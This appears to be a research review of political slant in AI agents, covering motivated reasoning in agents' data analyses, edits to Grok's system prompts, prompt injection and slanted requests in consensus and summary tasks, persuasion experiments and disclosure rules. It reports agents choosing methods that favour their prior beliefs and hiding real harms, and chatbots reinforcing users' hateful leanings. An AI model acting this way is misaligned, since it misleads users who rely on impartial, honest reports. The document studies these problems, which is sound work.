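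Before the analyses, Yang asked the agents which claims they found more likely. They thought alcohol was more likely than vaccination to cause the cancer, and that fraud was more likely in Venezuela than in the United States. Their analyses shifted toward these beliefs, although the numbers were the same. In 100% of the alcohol runs but only 12% of the vaccine runs, GLM-5.2 found that the exposure caused the cancer.

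Some of this could be rational. Under Bayesian reasoning, which combines new evidence with prior beliefs, a person with good reason to think that vaccines don't cause throat cancer should want strong evidence before changing their mind. But the agents also had to report an estimate from the data, and those estimates were lower for the vaccine. A user who asks what a dataset shows would not expect the agent's prior beliefs to affect the answer, especially if the report doesn't mention them.

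Yang used two versions of the medical data to look for motivated reasoning in the agents' choice of method. The exposure caused cancer in the first version and had no effect in the second. Both contained the same trap. Adjusting for medical visits and medicines recorded after the exposure hid the harm in the first version and created false evidence of harm in the second. The table shows how often each agent made this mistake in its final analysis.

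| Agent | Real harm: alcohol | Real harm: vaccine | No harm: alcohol | No harm: vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 8% | 12% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 40% | 72% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If an agent simply believed that later medical visits matter more for vaccines than for alcohol, it would make the mistake more often with vaccines in both versions. GLM-5.2 and Gemini instead made it more often when it led to the answer they already favoured. Claude's results fit this pattern only in part, since it often made the mistake when doing so hid a real harm of the vaccine, but never when it would have falsely blamed alcohol. Yang calls the evidence suggestive, which seems right because each figure comes from about 50 runs and the Gemini differences are small.

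The search records are consistent with this. When the vaccine really was harmful, Claude ran another 4.5 commands on average after first fitting the correct analysis, compared with 1.1 for alcohol. This resembles the behaviour of the pro-immigration agent, which looked for confounds after an unwelcome result, except that no prompt had told Claude what to believe.

Clearer instructions narrowed the gap between the vaccine and alcohol results. When Yang told GLM-5.2 to estimate the total causal effect, the share of vaccine runs that found harm rose from 12% to 28%. It rose to 46% when the data description also made clear that the visits and medicines came after the exposure. The alcohol figure stayed at 100%, so more than half of the original 88-point gap remained.

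GPT-5.6 Sol often applied the same analytical rule whatever the results, and in the medical and war tasks its verdicts hardly changed with the description. But it was more likely to find fraud in election data from Venezuela than in election data from the United States.

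## How could a changed prompt exploit this, and would it sway people?

In the experiments so far, the researchers wrote the prompts and knew what was in them. Users of a real product usually see only the answers, so they have no direct way to tell if someone has slipped a political slant into the instructions.

### Who can change an agent's instructions?

The developer that trains the model has the widest reach, because changing the weights can change the default political lean of every product built on the model. Changing the weights is slow and expensive compared with editing a few lines of a prompt.

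An operator can get a quicker effect by editing the system prompt, which takes minutes, affects every user of the product and is easy to undo. A company could use this to make its chatbot describe a political party, a law the company wants or the company's owner more favorably. Any employee with access to the prompt can do the same, with or without permission.

A user who changes a prompt normally affects only their own conversation. The change matters politically when other people see the result, for example when someone asks for a slanted summary of a debate and passes it off as neutral, or when a chatbot replies in public.

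An outsider can put instructions in text that the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a response to a public consultation. The model receives this text along with its real instructions and may treat part of it as an instruction too. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection. The agent could then produce a summary or ranking that favours the outsider's side, while readers think the system is impartial.

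In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) separates attacks that need only a user's access from those that require more access, such as tampering with training data or an application's settings. An organisation can restrict access to its training data and settings, but it can't block text from citizens if the system's purpose is to collect their views.

### Grok and the unauthorised edits

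The best-documented real cases involve Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI both develops and operates. People can tag Grok on the social network X, which Musk also owns, and it replies in public, so a slanted instruction affects what many people see, including those who never asked it anything.

*Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that in February 2025, users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation and told it to show its thinking. Its response revealed an instruction to ignore sources that said Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had made the change because they thought it would help, that Musk was not involved, and that xAI had reversed it.

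In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball, animals or taxes. The phrase refers to an unfounded claim about organised killings of white farmers. On 15 May, xAI said that an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish its prompts and to prevent employees from changing them without review.

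The May edit was easy to notice because Grok changed the subject. The reply about baseball that Czopek quotes didn't endorse the claim, and it mentioned that South African courts had called it imagined. The February edit affected only one kind of question and became known because users saw the instruction. A careful editor would prefer an edit like February's, which suggests that the cases the public knows about may be the clumsier ones.

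### Sixteen hours in July

Over the 4 July weekend, xAI published new instructions telling Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. According to *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), such claims had to be substantiated. Users soon reported that Grok's answers had moved to the right. One said that Grok had called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and had cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

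On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic comments, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI took it offline that evening and later apologised. In the explanation reproduced in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI blamed a separate update rather than the published instructions. It said the update, made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, had accidentally restored some old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours.

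xAI's staff then ran experiments to find out which lines had caused the posts. They blamed three:

- one that told Grok to be blunt and unafraid of offending people who are politically correct;
- one that told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering;
- one that told it to reply like a human and be engaging.

Only the line about bluntness is about politics. The other two describe a lively conversational style, and a reviewer looking for political bias would probably approve them. But a chatbot that copies the tone of a thread on X can easily copy its politics too. xAI said Grok reinforced whatever leanings users had already shown, including hate speech.

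Some of those users were hostile. The antisemitic replies followed posts from a troll account with a Jewish-sounding name, and another user asked Grok which historical figure would best deal with the supposed problem. Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". On this account, careless editing helped people on X manipulate the chatbot.

The explanation is plausible, but it suits xAI because it moves the blame from instructions the company had chosen to ones it had meant to retire. Both changes came within days of the posts, so we can't tell from the timing which mattered more. On 15 July, xAI brought back a prompt that allowed "politically incorrect" answers, so the company at least behaved as if that wording was safe.

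### Deliberate steering and the 41 questions

Other changes to Grok look intentional. WUSF (2025), an American public radio station, reports that a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered misinformation and disinformation. Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, one of Musk's concerns.

The New York Times tested whether such changes formed a pattern. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, reporters took 41 political questions from NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago. They put the questions to Grok through its developer interface, using the system prompts xAI had used on different dates to recreate earlier versions of the public chatbot.

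One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the 16 May prompt, Grok declined to answer without neutral statistics. In June, Musk criticised Grok for telling a user that right-wing violence tends to be deadlier, a claim that several studies support. With the 6 July prompt, Grok answered that the left was associated with more violent incidents.

By 11 July, the changes had moved Grok to the right on more than half of the questions, particularly those about government and the economy. They had moved it to the left on about a third, mostly those about social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the Times passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025).

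The newspaper saw this as a sign of the limits on Musk's control, but it may reflect these particular prompts more than prompts in general. An instruction to distrust the media or to be politically incorrect doesn't state a position on abortion, so the model has to infer one. Explicit personas leave less to infer, and the ones Bućan and colleagues wrote moved recent models, including Grok, a long way on social questions.

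The changes also varied in direction over time. heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"* reports that xAI's first update after the Hitler posts moved Grok's answers clearly to the left, and that the company reversed it within days.

The strongest evidence that the prompts caused the slant comes from a version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses without these instructions. On the same questions, it gave much more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. The comparison with ChatGPT and Gemini is loose, because both usually lean left on political tests. But the difference between the two versions of Grok shows that the public version's position came largely from editable text.

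xAI has also written personas with a slant built in. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* found that Grok's website was exposing the prompts for several characters, including one that xAI had told to convince users that a secret global cabal controls the world. Anyone who opens a conspiracy-theorist character has some warning of what to expect. A person who asks the ordinary Grok about political violence has none.

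### Slanted summaries of Congress

Anyone can send a model a loaded request, even an outside attacker who can't edit its system prompt. Panchagnula, Coburn and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Mitigation of Adversarial Political Bias in Large Language Models*, measured how such requests affect summaries. They had five small models write 100-word summaries of the transcripts of 100 videos of US congressional proceedings, taken from the archive of C-SPAN, a public-affairs broadcaster.

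Each model received a neutral request, a liberal one and a conservative one. The slanted requests contained phrases typical of one side, such as "marginalized communities" or "traditional American values". The assigned role was always "helpful assistant", so a check for partisan personas alone would have found nothing.

A larger model scored the summaries for political neutrality from 1 (extremely biased) to 5 (unbiased). Summaries written from neutral requests averaged 4.24. The paper reports an average of 2.14 for slanted requests, but the scores it lists for the five models average about 1.72. The drop was therefore either 2.1 or 2.5 points on a scale that spans four points.

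The summaries also became less accurate and less complete. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the score for sticking to the facts in the transcript fell from 4.87 to about 1.9 with either slant, and the score for covering the main points fell from 4.01 to about 2.1. A 70-billion-parameter Llama did only a little better. Its neutrality score fell from 4.40 to 1.30 with the liberal request and 2.00 with the conservative one.

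Panchagnula and colleagues then tried jailbreak prompts, which are meant to make a model abandon its safety rules. The models refused or sidestepped only about 7% of 1,200 of these prompts. The attacks were no more effective than ordinary slanted requests, so a user can get a partisan summary from these models without a jailbreak. The first drafts that the five models wrote in response to the jailbreaks averaged about 2.5 for neutrality, which is less biased than the 1.7 for ordinary slanted requests.

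Whether this counts as a weakness depends on who reads the summary. It works as intended for a campaign worker who asks for a conservative account of a debate, but it could mislead someone who finds the same text on a news site with no sign of how it was produced. The scores also call for some caution, since a language model assigned all of them and no human raters checked them.

### One participant against a group

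Gudiño-Rosero studied a case where someone without special access slants a language model's output. Augmented democracy is the idea that software agents could help citizens take part in many more decisions, for instance by standing in for them or finding common ground between them. In a 2023 experiment in the UK, groups of about five people wrote short opinions on policy questions, and a language model turned each group's opinions into a consensus statement.

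Gudiño-Rosero took 62 of those questions, all beginning with "Should", and replaced one person's opinion with a text designed to control the result. Seven small models then wrote consensus statements with and without the inserted text, and a classifier sorted each statement into agreement, disagreement or ambiguity. The analysis included only the 35,521 pairs in which the original statement had matched the majority view.

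| Original consensus | Aim of the inserted text | Share that moved to the attacker's side |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | Support the policy | 79.2% |
| Disagreement | Support the policy | 58% |
| Ambiguous | Oppose the policy | 49.2% |
| Agreement | Oppose the policy | 35.3% |

Some of these changes would have happened even if the inserted text had been an honest opinion, because it replaced a real one. In an evenly split group, swapping one person for an honest supporter could rightly turn an ambiguous result into agreement. The same swap can flip a three-to-two majority but not a four-to-one majority, so the 58% is more worrying than the 79.2%, though the figures do not separate narrow majorities from wide ones. A control with honest replacement opinions would show how much of the effect comes from the attack.

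Texts that gave the model orders, or declared agreement impossible, changed more results than emotional appeals, false expert endorsements and invented statistics. This suggests that the models did more than count one changed vote. They apparently treated a participant's words as instructions rather than being persuaded by the participant's argument.

Gudiño-Rosero compared the altered results with the 2024 manifestos of British and Irish parties. In nearly all the models, attacks succeeded more often when they favoured the positions of right-wing unionist parties than those of left-wing pro-independence parties. This is surprising because the models usually lean left. One possible reason is that texts supporting a policy worked better than texts opposing one, so a party would benefit if the questions happened to propose policies it wanted.

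The study used models that were small enough to run on a single processor or cheap to access, and larger models may resist better. In one of the models tested, a combination of defences cut the share of altered results from 57.9% to 20.2%.

### Why a persona without politics is harder to notice

A reviewer or a simple keyword search will find the words "lifelong conservative voter" in a system prompt, but both will miss the political slant in the biography of a churchgoing hardware-shop owner. To find the biography's political effect, someone has to ask the model political questions with and without it and compare the answers.

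An operator can also defend a biography more easily than a party label. A company that labels its assistant a Republican has to explain why, but a friendly character with a home town and a hobby looks like ordinary product design. An operator can create a slanted persona without meaning to, so intent is hard to prove from the text alone.

An ordinary biography hides a political slant better than a political label does, but Bernardelle and colleagues found that it also moves a model's answers much less. An operator could recover some of the effect by testing many harmless-looking biographies and keeping one that leans the desired way, much as Civelli and colleagues did to find extreme personas for their research.

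A small shift is also harder for users to detect. Someone who asks three questions about tax would not notice a one-point move to the right, because a model's answers vary about that much with the wording of a question. Only someone who collected many answers could tell the shift from this variation.

### Do slanted answers change people's minds?

The effects described so far are on models. The closest test of how a slanted persona affects people is *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats online and had each chat with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Hidden text before every message made the model liberal or conservative, and a control group used a neutral version. The researchers did not tell participants that the model might be biased.

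In one task, participants discussed obscure topics on which they were unlikely to have firm views, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to end than ordinary marriage and which conservatives tend to support. They rated their opinions on a seven-point scale before and after the discussion. Democrats who used the conservative model had about 2.7 times the odds of a more conservative change in opinion than Democrats who used the neutral one. Republicans who used the liberal model moved towards the liberal side.

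On topics that liberals tend to support, the conservative model reduced support among both parties, but the liberal model had no more effect than the neutral one, which had already moved both groups towards the liberal position. This looks like an effect of the default lean, although Fisher and colleagues suggest that it may have more to do with people's unsettled views on obscure questions.

In the other task, participants played a mayor dividing a city's budget among four services. They proposed a budget, discussed it with the model and submitted a final version. The table shows the average change, in percentage points of the budget, for participants who used a model with the opposite political leaning to their own.

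| Service | Democrats with the conservative model | Republicans with the liberal model |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

These are sizeable changes after an average of about five messages. All three versions of the model relied on much the same persuasive techniques but differed in emphasis. The conservative version wrote more about safety and security, and the liberal one more about fairness and equality. One would expect an ideological persona to work this way, and it is hard to object to any single sentence it produces.

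The study is limited because it used one model that is now very old, tested people only immediately afterwards, and asked them about topics and a budget in which they had no personal stake.

### The large persuasion experiments

Two much larger studies appeared in December 2025, one in Nature and one in Science. Both used chatbots instructed to persuade people, so they measure how persuasive a model can be when given that instruction.

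In the Nature study, Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 election. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that the conversations increased support for the model's candidate by 2–3 points on a 100-point scale. About a third of the effect remained a month later. For comparison, they estimate that political advertising moves vote choices by less than one percentage point.

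People who initially disagreed with the chatbot moved most. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* reports a shift of 3.9 points among likely Trump voters who talked to the pro-Harris model. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, the shift was about 10 points. The largest shift was among 500 people in Massachusetts who discussed a ballot measure on psychedelic drugs, according to Scientific American. This is presumably because opinions on an unfamiliar measure are easier to change than opinions on Donald Trump.

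For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinions by 11.8 points out of 100 compared with a control group. GPT-4.5 moved them by 10.5 and Grok 3 by 9.1. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, 36–42% of the effect remained.

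The models persuaded people mostly by giving them information. Models told to use facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be persuasive. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The Nature study found that models made more inaccurate claims when they supported right-leaning candidates. David Rand, a senior author of both papers, warns in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that accurate claims can also mislead if the model leaves out other information.

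Tailoring the argument to the listener added less than half a point on average. This gives some reason to doubt that a chatbot would be much more persuasive if it adopted a persona like the listener's. But the experiment tailored the arguments and did not give the model a matching identity.

Newer models are at least as persuasive as these. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 people and seven models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first, chatbots raised support for lower college fees for illegal immigrants by 20.3 percentage points, while a campaign video raised it by 13.5. Claude was the most persuasive model and Grok the least, and no model in that experiment refused the task.

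The 20-point figure counts people who moved from "not in favour" to "in favour", while the Science study measured points on a scale, so the first effect isn't twice the second. The comparison with the video also favours the chatbots somewhat, because a video of 30 to 60 seconds contains far fewer words than the 614 that a chatbot typically wrote. It is still a fair test of whether a campaign would do better with a chatbot than with an advert once it has somebody's attention.

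Chen and colleagues got mixed results from telling models to use information. The instruction slightly increased the persuasive effect of Claude and Grok in the first experiment, but cut GPT-4.1's from 17.1 to 12.7 points. An instruction that makes one model more persuasive may therefore make another less persuasive.

### Does knowing about the slant protect people?

If readers discount a source they know is partisan, a hidden persona should persuade better than a labelled one. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested this with 2,144 Americans who each held a view most economists reject, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT tried to correct the view in three rounds of conversation. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT had learned from data skewed towards the party they opposed.

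Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, which is 28% less. The share of people who abandoned the view completely was 34.4% without a warning and 22.1% with the strongest one. People who had read the warning wrote more and argued back against the chatbot.

The warning reduced the effect, but almost three quarters of it remained. It also told readers that the model was biased against their own party. People may be less suspicious of a chatbot that shares their politics, and labeling its bias could even make it more convincing to them.

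Fisher and colleagues found that only 54% of the people who had used a biased model recognised the bias, and that their views shifted about as much as everyone else's in that group. This can be reconciled with DiGiuseppe and Robison's result. Only about 100 people in the earlier Fisher study noticed the bias, too few to reveal a moderate difference, and they may have noticed it only after it had influenced them. DiGiuseppe and Robison's evidence is stronger because they chose at random who received a warning and gave it before the conversation.

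### From conversations to influence accounts

The large experiments may overstate what a persona would do in daily use. The models were instructed to persuade, while an assistant with a political persona may only answer the user's question. The studies also kept participants talking. Vargiu and Nai note that people outside a laboratory can ignore a source and hear many competing messages. However, participants in the Nature study knew that the model would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) notes. That could have made them more guarded than users of a chatbot with a hidden slant.

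None of these experiments compared a party label with a biography that only hints at politics. Researchers could do this by giving people the same assistant with either the label or the biography, telling neither version to persuade, and measuring opinions a month later.

Fake accounts that post as ordinary partisans would also find it harder to sway people, because most people who see a post do not reply to it. Hackenburg and colleagues also had people read a single 200-word message from a model. Their figures imply that it moved opinions by about seven points, compared with about ten for a conversation. But those people had agreed to read the message, unlike someone scrolling past a post. The exaggerated style that Nudo and colleagues found in partisan agents might also make such accounts easier to spot.

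The number of people reached can matter more than the effect on each of them. Suppose a network of fake accounts reaches a million people, 1% of them get into a conversation, and each of those shifts by three points. The total shift is 30,000 points. If the operator of a chatbot with 50 million users edits its prompt and shifts each user by only a tenth of a point, the total is five million. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured such a small effect on users. They illustrate why view or follower counts alone are a poor measure of an influence account's effect, and why an operator with an existing audience starts with a large advantage.

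## What should be disclosed about an agent's persona?

An operator could tell users four things about a chatbot with a political persona: that it is an AI, that it has a political outlook, exactly what its prompt contains, and how that prompt has changed over time. These disclosures address different problems, so an operator could make one in full and still leave users misinformed.

### Four kinds of disclosure

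Telling people they are dealing with an AI helps most against fake accounts. A voter who argues online with a "retired teacher from Ohio" would at least learn that the teacher does not exist. Disclosure does much less for someone who opens Grok or ChatGPT, because they already know they are using software. Participants in the Nature experiments knew that a model would try to persuade them, and their opinions still moved.

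Telling people about an agent's political outlook gives them a reason to be sceptical, and the warnings in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment made the chatbot somewhat less persuasive. But operators can only disclose an outlook they know about, and an operator who wrote a harmless-looking biography for an agent may not know that the biography has a political effect. Labels could also lead people to assume that unlabelled chatbots are neutral, when most models lean left on abstract political questions even without a persona.

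Publishing the exact prompt lets outsiders test its political effect. Few users would do this, so the benefit would come mainly through journalists and researchers. A published prompt can't reveal a slant that comes from training or from text the product adds later, such as stored facts about the user. It also doesn't prove that the company is using that prompt.

A record of changes to an agent's prompt can show edits that were live only briefly. The instructions that xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts were live for less than a day, and reading Grok's current prompt would not reveal them. However, a company that keeps its own record can leave edits out.

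### What companies publish

xAI began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, after the "white genocide" episode in May 2025. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) reports that someone had bypassed the company's existing review process for prompt changes, and that xAI did not name the person. The xAI repository covers both the chat assistant and the bot that replies on X. GitHub stores earlier versions of each file, so readers can see what changed and when.

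The software developer Simon Willison (2025) used these records in July 2025 to see how xAI had changed Grok 4's prompt. When users asked "What do you think?", the model had sometimes searched for the views of Elon Musk or xAI so that it could match them. After xAI announced the change, Willison found the new line, an instruction to base answers on independent analysis, not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

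Outsiders could not have confirmed this kind of change from a few answers. But xAI said the model's habit of consulting Musk came from its own reasoning about which company had made it. If so, someone who read the earlier prompt would have found no instruction to consult him.

The repository was also incomplete. Willison found that its published history had never included the line about not being afraid to offend "people who are politically correct", which xAI had blamed for the antisemitic posts. xAI was updating the repository by hand, and Willison recommended publishing every new prompt automatically when it goes live. This would prevent accidental gaps, though a company could still switch the system off.

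Anthropic publishes the prompts for its Claude apps and has promised to log changes to them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (November 2025), a comparison of AI companies. The promise doesn't cover the interface through which other companies build products on Claude. The published text also leaves out descriptions of Claude's tools, such as web search, and those descriptions could affect which sources it consults.

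In the same comparison, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta disclosed nothing about the system prompts of their leading models. The Future of Life Institute noted in an earlier edition of the comparison that Meta and DeepSeek released their models' weights, which lets anyone who hosts a copy write their own prompt. Neither company disclosed the prompt for its own hosted service.

The comparison covers only companies that develop models. A newspaper, campaign group or shop that builds a chatbot on somebody else's model writes its own system prompt, and users can't learn what that prompt contains from the developer's disclosures.

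### The case against publishing prompts

Companies can give two good reasons for keeping prompts private. The first is commercial secrecy, since a long prompt may take months of testing to develop and a competitor could copy it in a minute. The second is that people who can read the instructions can look for ways around them. For example, a troll who knew that Grok had to reflect the tone of the post it was answering could write an offensive post to provoke an offensive reply.

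The main reply to the first argument is that prompts leak anyway, because users can often get a model to repeat its instructions. *System Prompts Leaks*, a public collection, includes prompts for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Instant and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. A determined competitor can therefore read much of what these companies withhold, while ordinary users don't know these prompts exist. A leak is still a poor substitute for publication, because the text may be incomplete or partly invented by the model, and the company doesn't have to confirm it.

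The events of July 2025 weaken the second argument. Hostile users got the posts they wanted from Grok even though at least one of the lines xAI blamed was not public. A safeguard that works only while it is secret is also weak. Still, publication must make some attacks easier, and nobody seems to have measured by how much.

One compromise would be to publish only the instructions about politics. In Grok's case, this would have left out two of the three lines that xAI blamed, because they were about tone and style.

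A better compromise is to show the full prompt to a regulator in confidence. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already agree to something similar, which is to describe their models' intended behaviour in reports to the EU's AI Office. *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* points out that these descriptions should include the system prompts of the companies' own products. The paper also suggests checking the companies' honesty by comparing the reported prompts with ones that third parties have extracted. Users would still have to trust the regulator to notice a political slant and act on it.

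Publishing the prompts seems most worthwhile for products that answer political questions for millions of people, because the public interest is largest there and outsiders are already trying to extract the prompts.

### What researchers should report

Researchers have fewer reasons for secrecy. Bertran et al. want researchers who use AI agents to publish their full prompts, code and data, and to report the results of many reasonable analyses instead of one. Reporting many analyses matters because agents can slant an analysis even when the prompt looks harmless, as Miao et al. and Yang found.

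For studies that use personas, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Personae?*, propose a checklist. It asks about six things:

- **Application:** what task is the persona for?
- **Population:** which group of people should it represent?
- **Data source:** where did the descriptions come from, and did a language model write any of them?
- **Ecological validity:** do the personas match real users, and would anyone talk to a model this way outside an experiment?
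- **Reproducibility:** can other researchers get all the personas and the code?
- **Generalisability:** what are the study's limits, who paid for it, and how might the researchers' own backgrounds have affected it?

The team based the checklist on a review of 63 studies from leading AI conferences between January 2023 and April 2025. Political views were among the more common persona traits, appearing in 16 studies. In 65% of the studies, the main text did not discuss whether the personas were representative, and 43% targeted an undefined "general population". Artificial set-ups were used in 60%, such as pasting survey traits into a prompt, which real users rarely do.

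Sharing was better, with about 70% of the studies linking to a code repository, but some repositories held only a few example personas or incomplete scripts. The review covers only papers with "persona" in the title or abstract and excludes preprints, so it may not describe the newest work.

A study can pass one part of the checklist and fail another. For example, anyone can reuse the PersonaHub descriptions, but they do not represent any real population.

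None of the 63 studies included a positionality statement, in which researchers describe their own background and how it might influence their work. Such a statement might help readers of political studies, since a team with no conservative members could easily make its conservative persona a caricature. Asking conservatives to check the persona would probably help more.

A study of ideological personas should also report the model's answers without one, as a baseline.

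### US rules for federal purchasing

In July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles: truth-seeking, which concerns accuracy and honesty about uncertainty, and ideological neutrality. It doesn't regulate models that companies sell to the public.

Under the neutrality principle, developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless those judgements are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". A model may therefore write a conservative case against a tax if the user asks for one. A persona that the interface labels as progressive would probably also be allowed. A hidden biography that a developer chose for its political effect would break the rule, but someone would have to show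 that the developer intended that effect. The principle also doesn't seem to cover a default lean that arises unintentionally from training data.

The order's own examples are not neutral. It names diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an ideological dogma and gives no example from the right. The official guidance restates the principle without the DEI example.

That guidance is OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House agency that oversees federal spending. It sets two levels of disclosure. At the minimum level, agencies must ask vendors for four things:

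- a policy on acceptable use;
- summary documents about the model, the system or its data;
- guides for users;
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles.

The OMB memo lists the system prompt only under the enhanced level of disclosure, which an agency may choose if it thinks it needs more information. At this level, an agency can also ask for the results of political bias tests and for any changes a reseller has made, including added system prompts. OMB says agencies may want this extra information for models the public will use. It also tells agencies to consider asking for updated disclosures when a vendor adds new features, which is the closest the memo comes to a record of changes.

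The order lets vendors satisfy the transparency requirement by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other relevant documents. Under the memo, those documents go to the agency, but the order's exception depends on what the end user can readily see. A citizen who uses a government chatbot could therefore not know about a slant that the vendor has fully documented for the agency.

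Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. In May, the Department of Energy's *Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) passed the requirements on to the department's purchasing staff. An agency can end a contract if the vendor refuses to fix a violation, and the vendor then pays for removing the model. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

### The EU's transparency duties

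The EU's AI Act covers products sold to the public as well as those governments use. Its transparency rules, in Article 50, have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Providers, the companies that develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, must make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious. They must also add machine-readable marks to AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rule. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

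The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a July amendment to the act, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including human oversight, but not the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI.

None of these rules requires a company to disclose a political persona. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that the notice must tell people about the system's "artificial, non-human nature". A chatbot with a hidden conservative persona could meet this requirement with a banner that reads "You are talking to an AI".

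The guidelines say that agents should also disclose on whose behalf they are acting, which comes closer to covering political outlook. A bot that argues with voters on behalf of a political party should therefore name the party, and most people could guess the bot's outlook from that. The disclosure wouldn't help if a company with no declared politics ran the bot. The guidelines explicitly include bots on social networks, although the people behind a covert influence campaign are unlikely to comply.

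Under a separate rule, deployers (organisations that use an AI system in their work) must label published text on matters of public interest, including politics, if AI generated or altered it. They don't need the label if a person has properly reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. The review must at least check the facts, but an accurate article can still be slanted, so a partisan editor could approve one without a label.

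The rule also leaves out private answers. For example, the European Commission does not count a news summary as published if only the person who asked for it can see it. Most political conversations with a chatbot would fall into this category, and so would most effects of a changed system prompt.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the act means. The European Commission approved the text in July, and its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) stated that the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption in all languages. The Commission's web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated in November, now offers the translations and describes the guidelines as adopted.

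### Should users choose the slant?

The exception in the US order raises the question of how a model should find out what slant a user wants. Political scientist Andrew Hall discusses this in *Don’t Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, a Free Systems essay written a week after the OMB memo. Hall's example is a user who asks whether the law should restrict gender-affirming medical care for minors, and then asks what they personally should think.

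The model could infer the user's politics from past conversations and tailor its answer to them without saying so. Hall opposes this because users wouldn't know which perspective they were getting or what it left out. People's intentions are also hard to read, since someone who asks a political question may be undecided, angry or just testing the model. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model agree too readily with users.

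Hall would rather have users choose a perspective openly, and suggests three designs:

- The model gives a neutral answer, then offers a follow-up from a named political perspective.
- The model shows answers from different perspectives side by side.
- The user picks a persona from a menu before discussing politics.

Hall built a simple prototype of the first design and discusses the drawbacks of all three. Users might ignore the follow-up, find several answers tiresome, or forget which persona they had chosen. Companies would also need each persona to be recognisable to the people it represents. Hall suggests having political groups help write the personas, or basing them on the published speeches of well-known politicians.

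The US guidance permits a slant that the user has asked for or can readily see. Hall argues that it encourages models to infer what users want, but the text doesn't go that far. It leaves open whether a history of liberal questions counts as asking for a liberal answer. If it doesn't count, quiet personalisation might break the rule, which would strengthen Hall's case for explicit choice. Hall discloses consulting income from Meta, which makes AI models, and from the investment firm a16z crypto.

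People offered a menu of personas may pick the side they already agree with and hear little else. Hall acknowledges this risk of echo chambers and cites research in which people preferred chatbots that shared their politics, even though those chatbots left them less informed. Openly labeling a persona may not protect such users much, because they chose it for agreeing with them.

Personas can also change more than the values in an answer. If Dash and colleagues' results carry over to such a menu, a user who picks a conservative perspective on gun control may get arithmetic errors along with the conservative priorities they expected. The persona may also be more partisan than real conservatives, as the agents that imitated users on X were.

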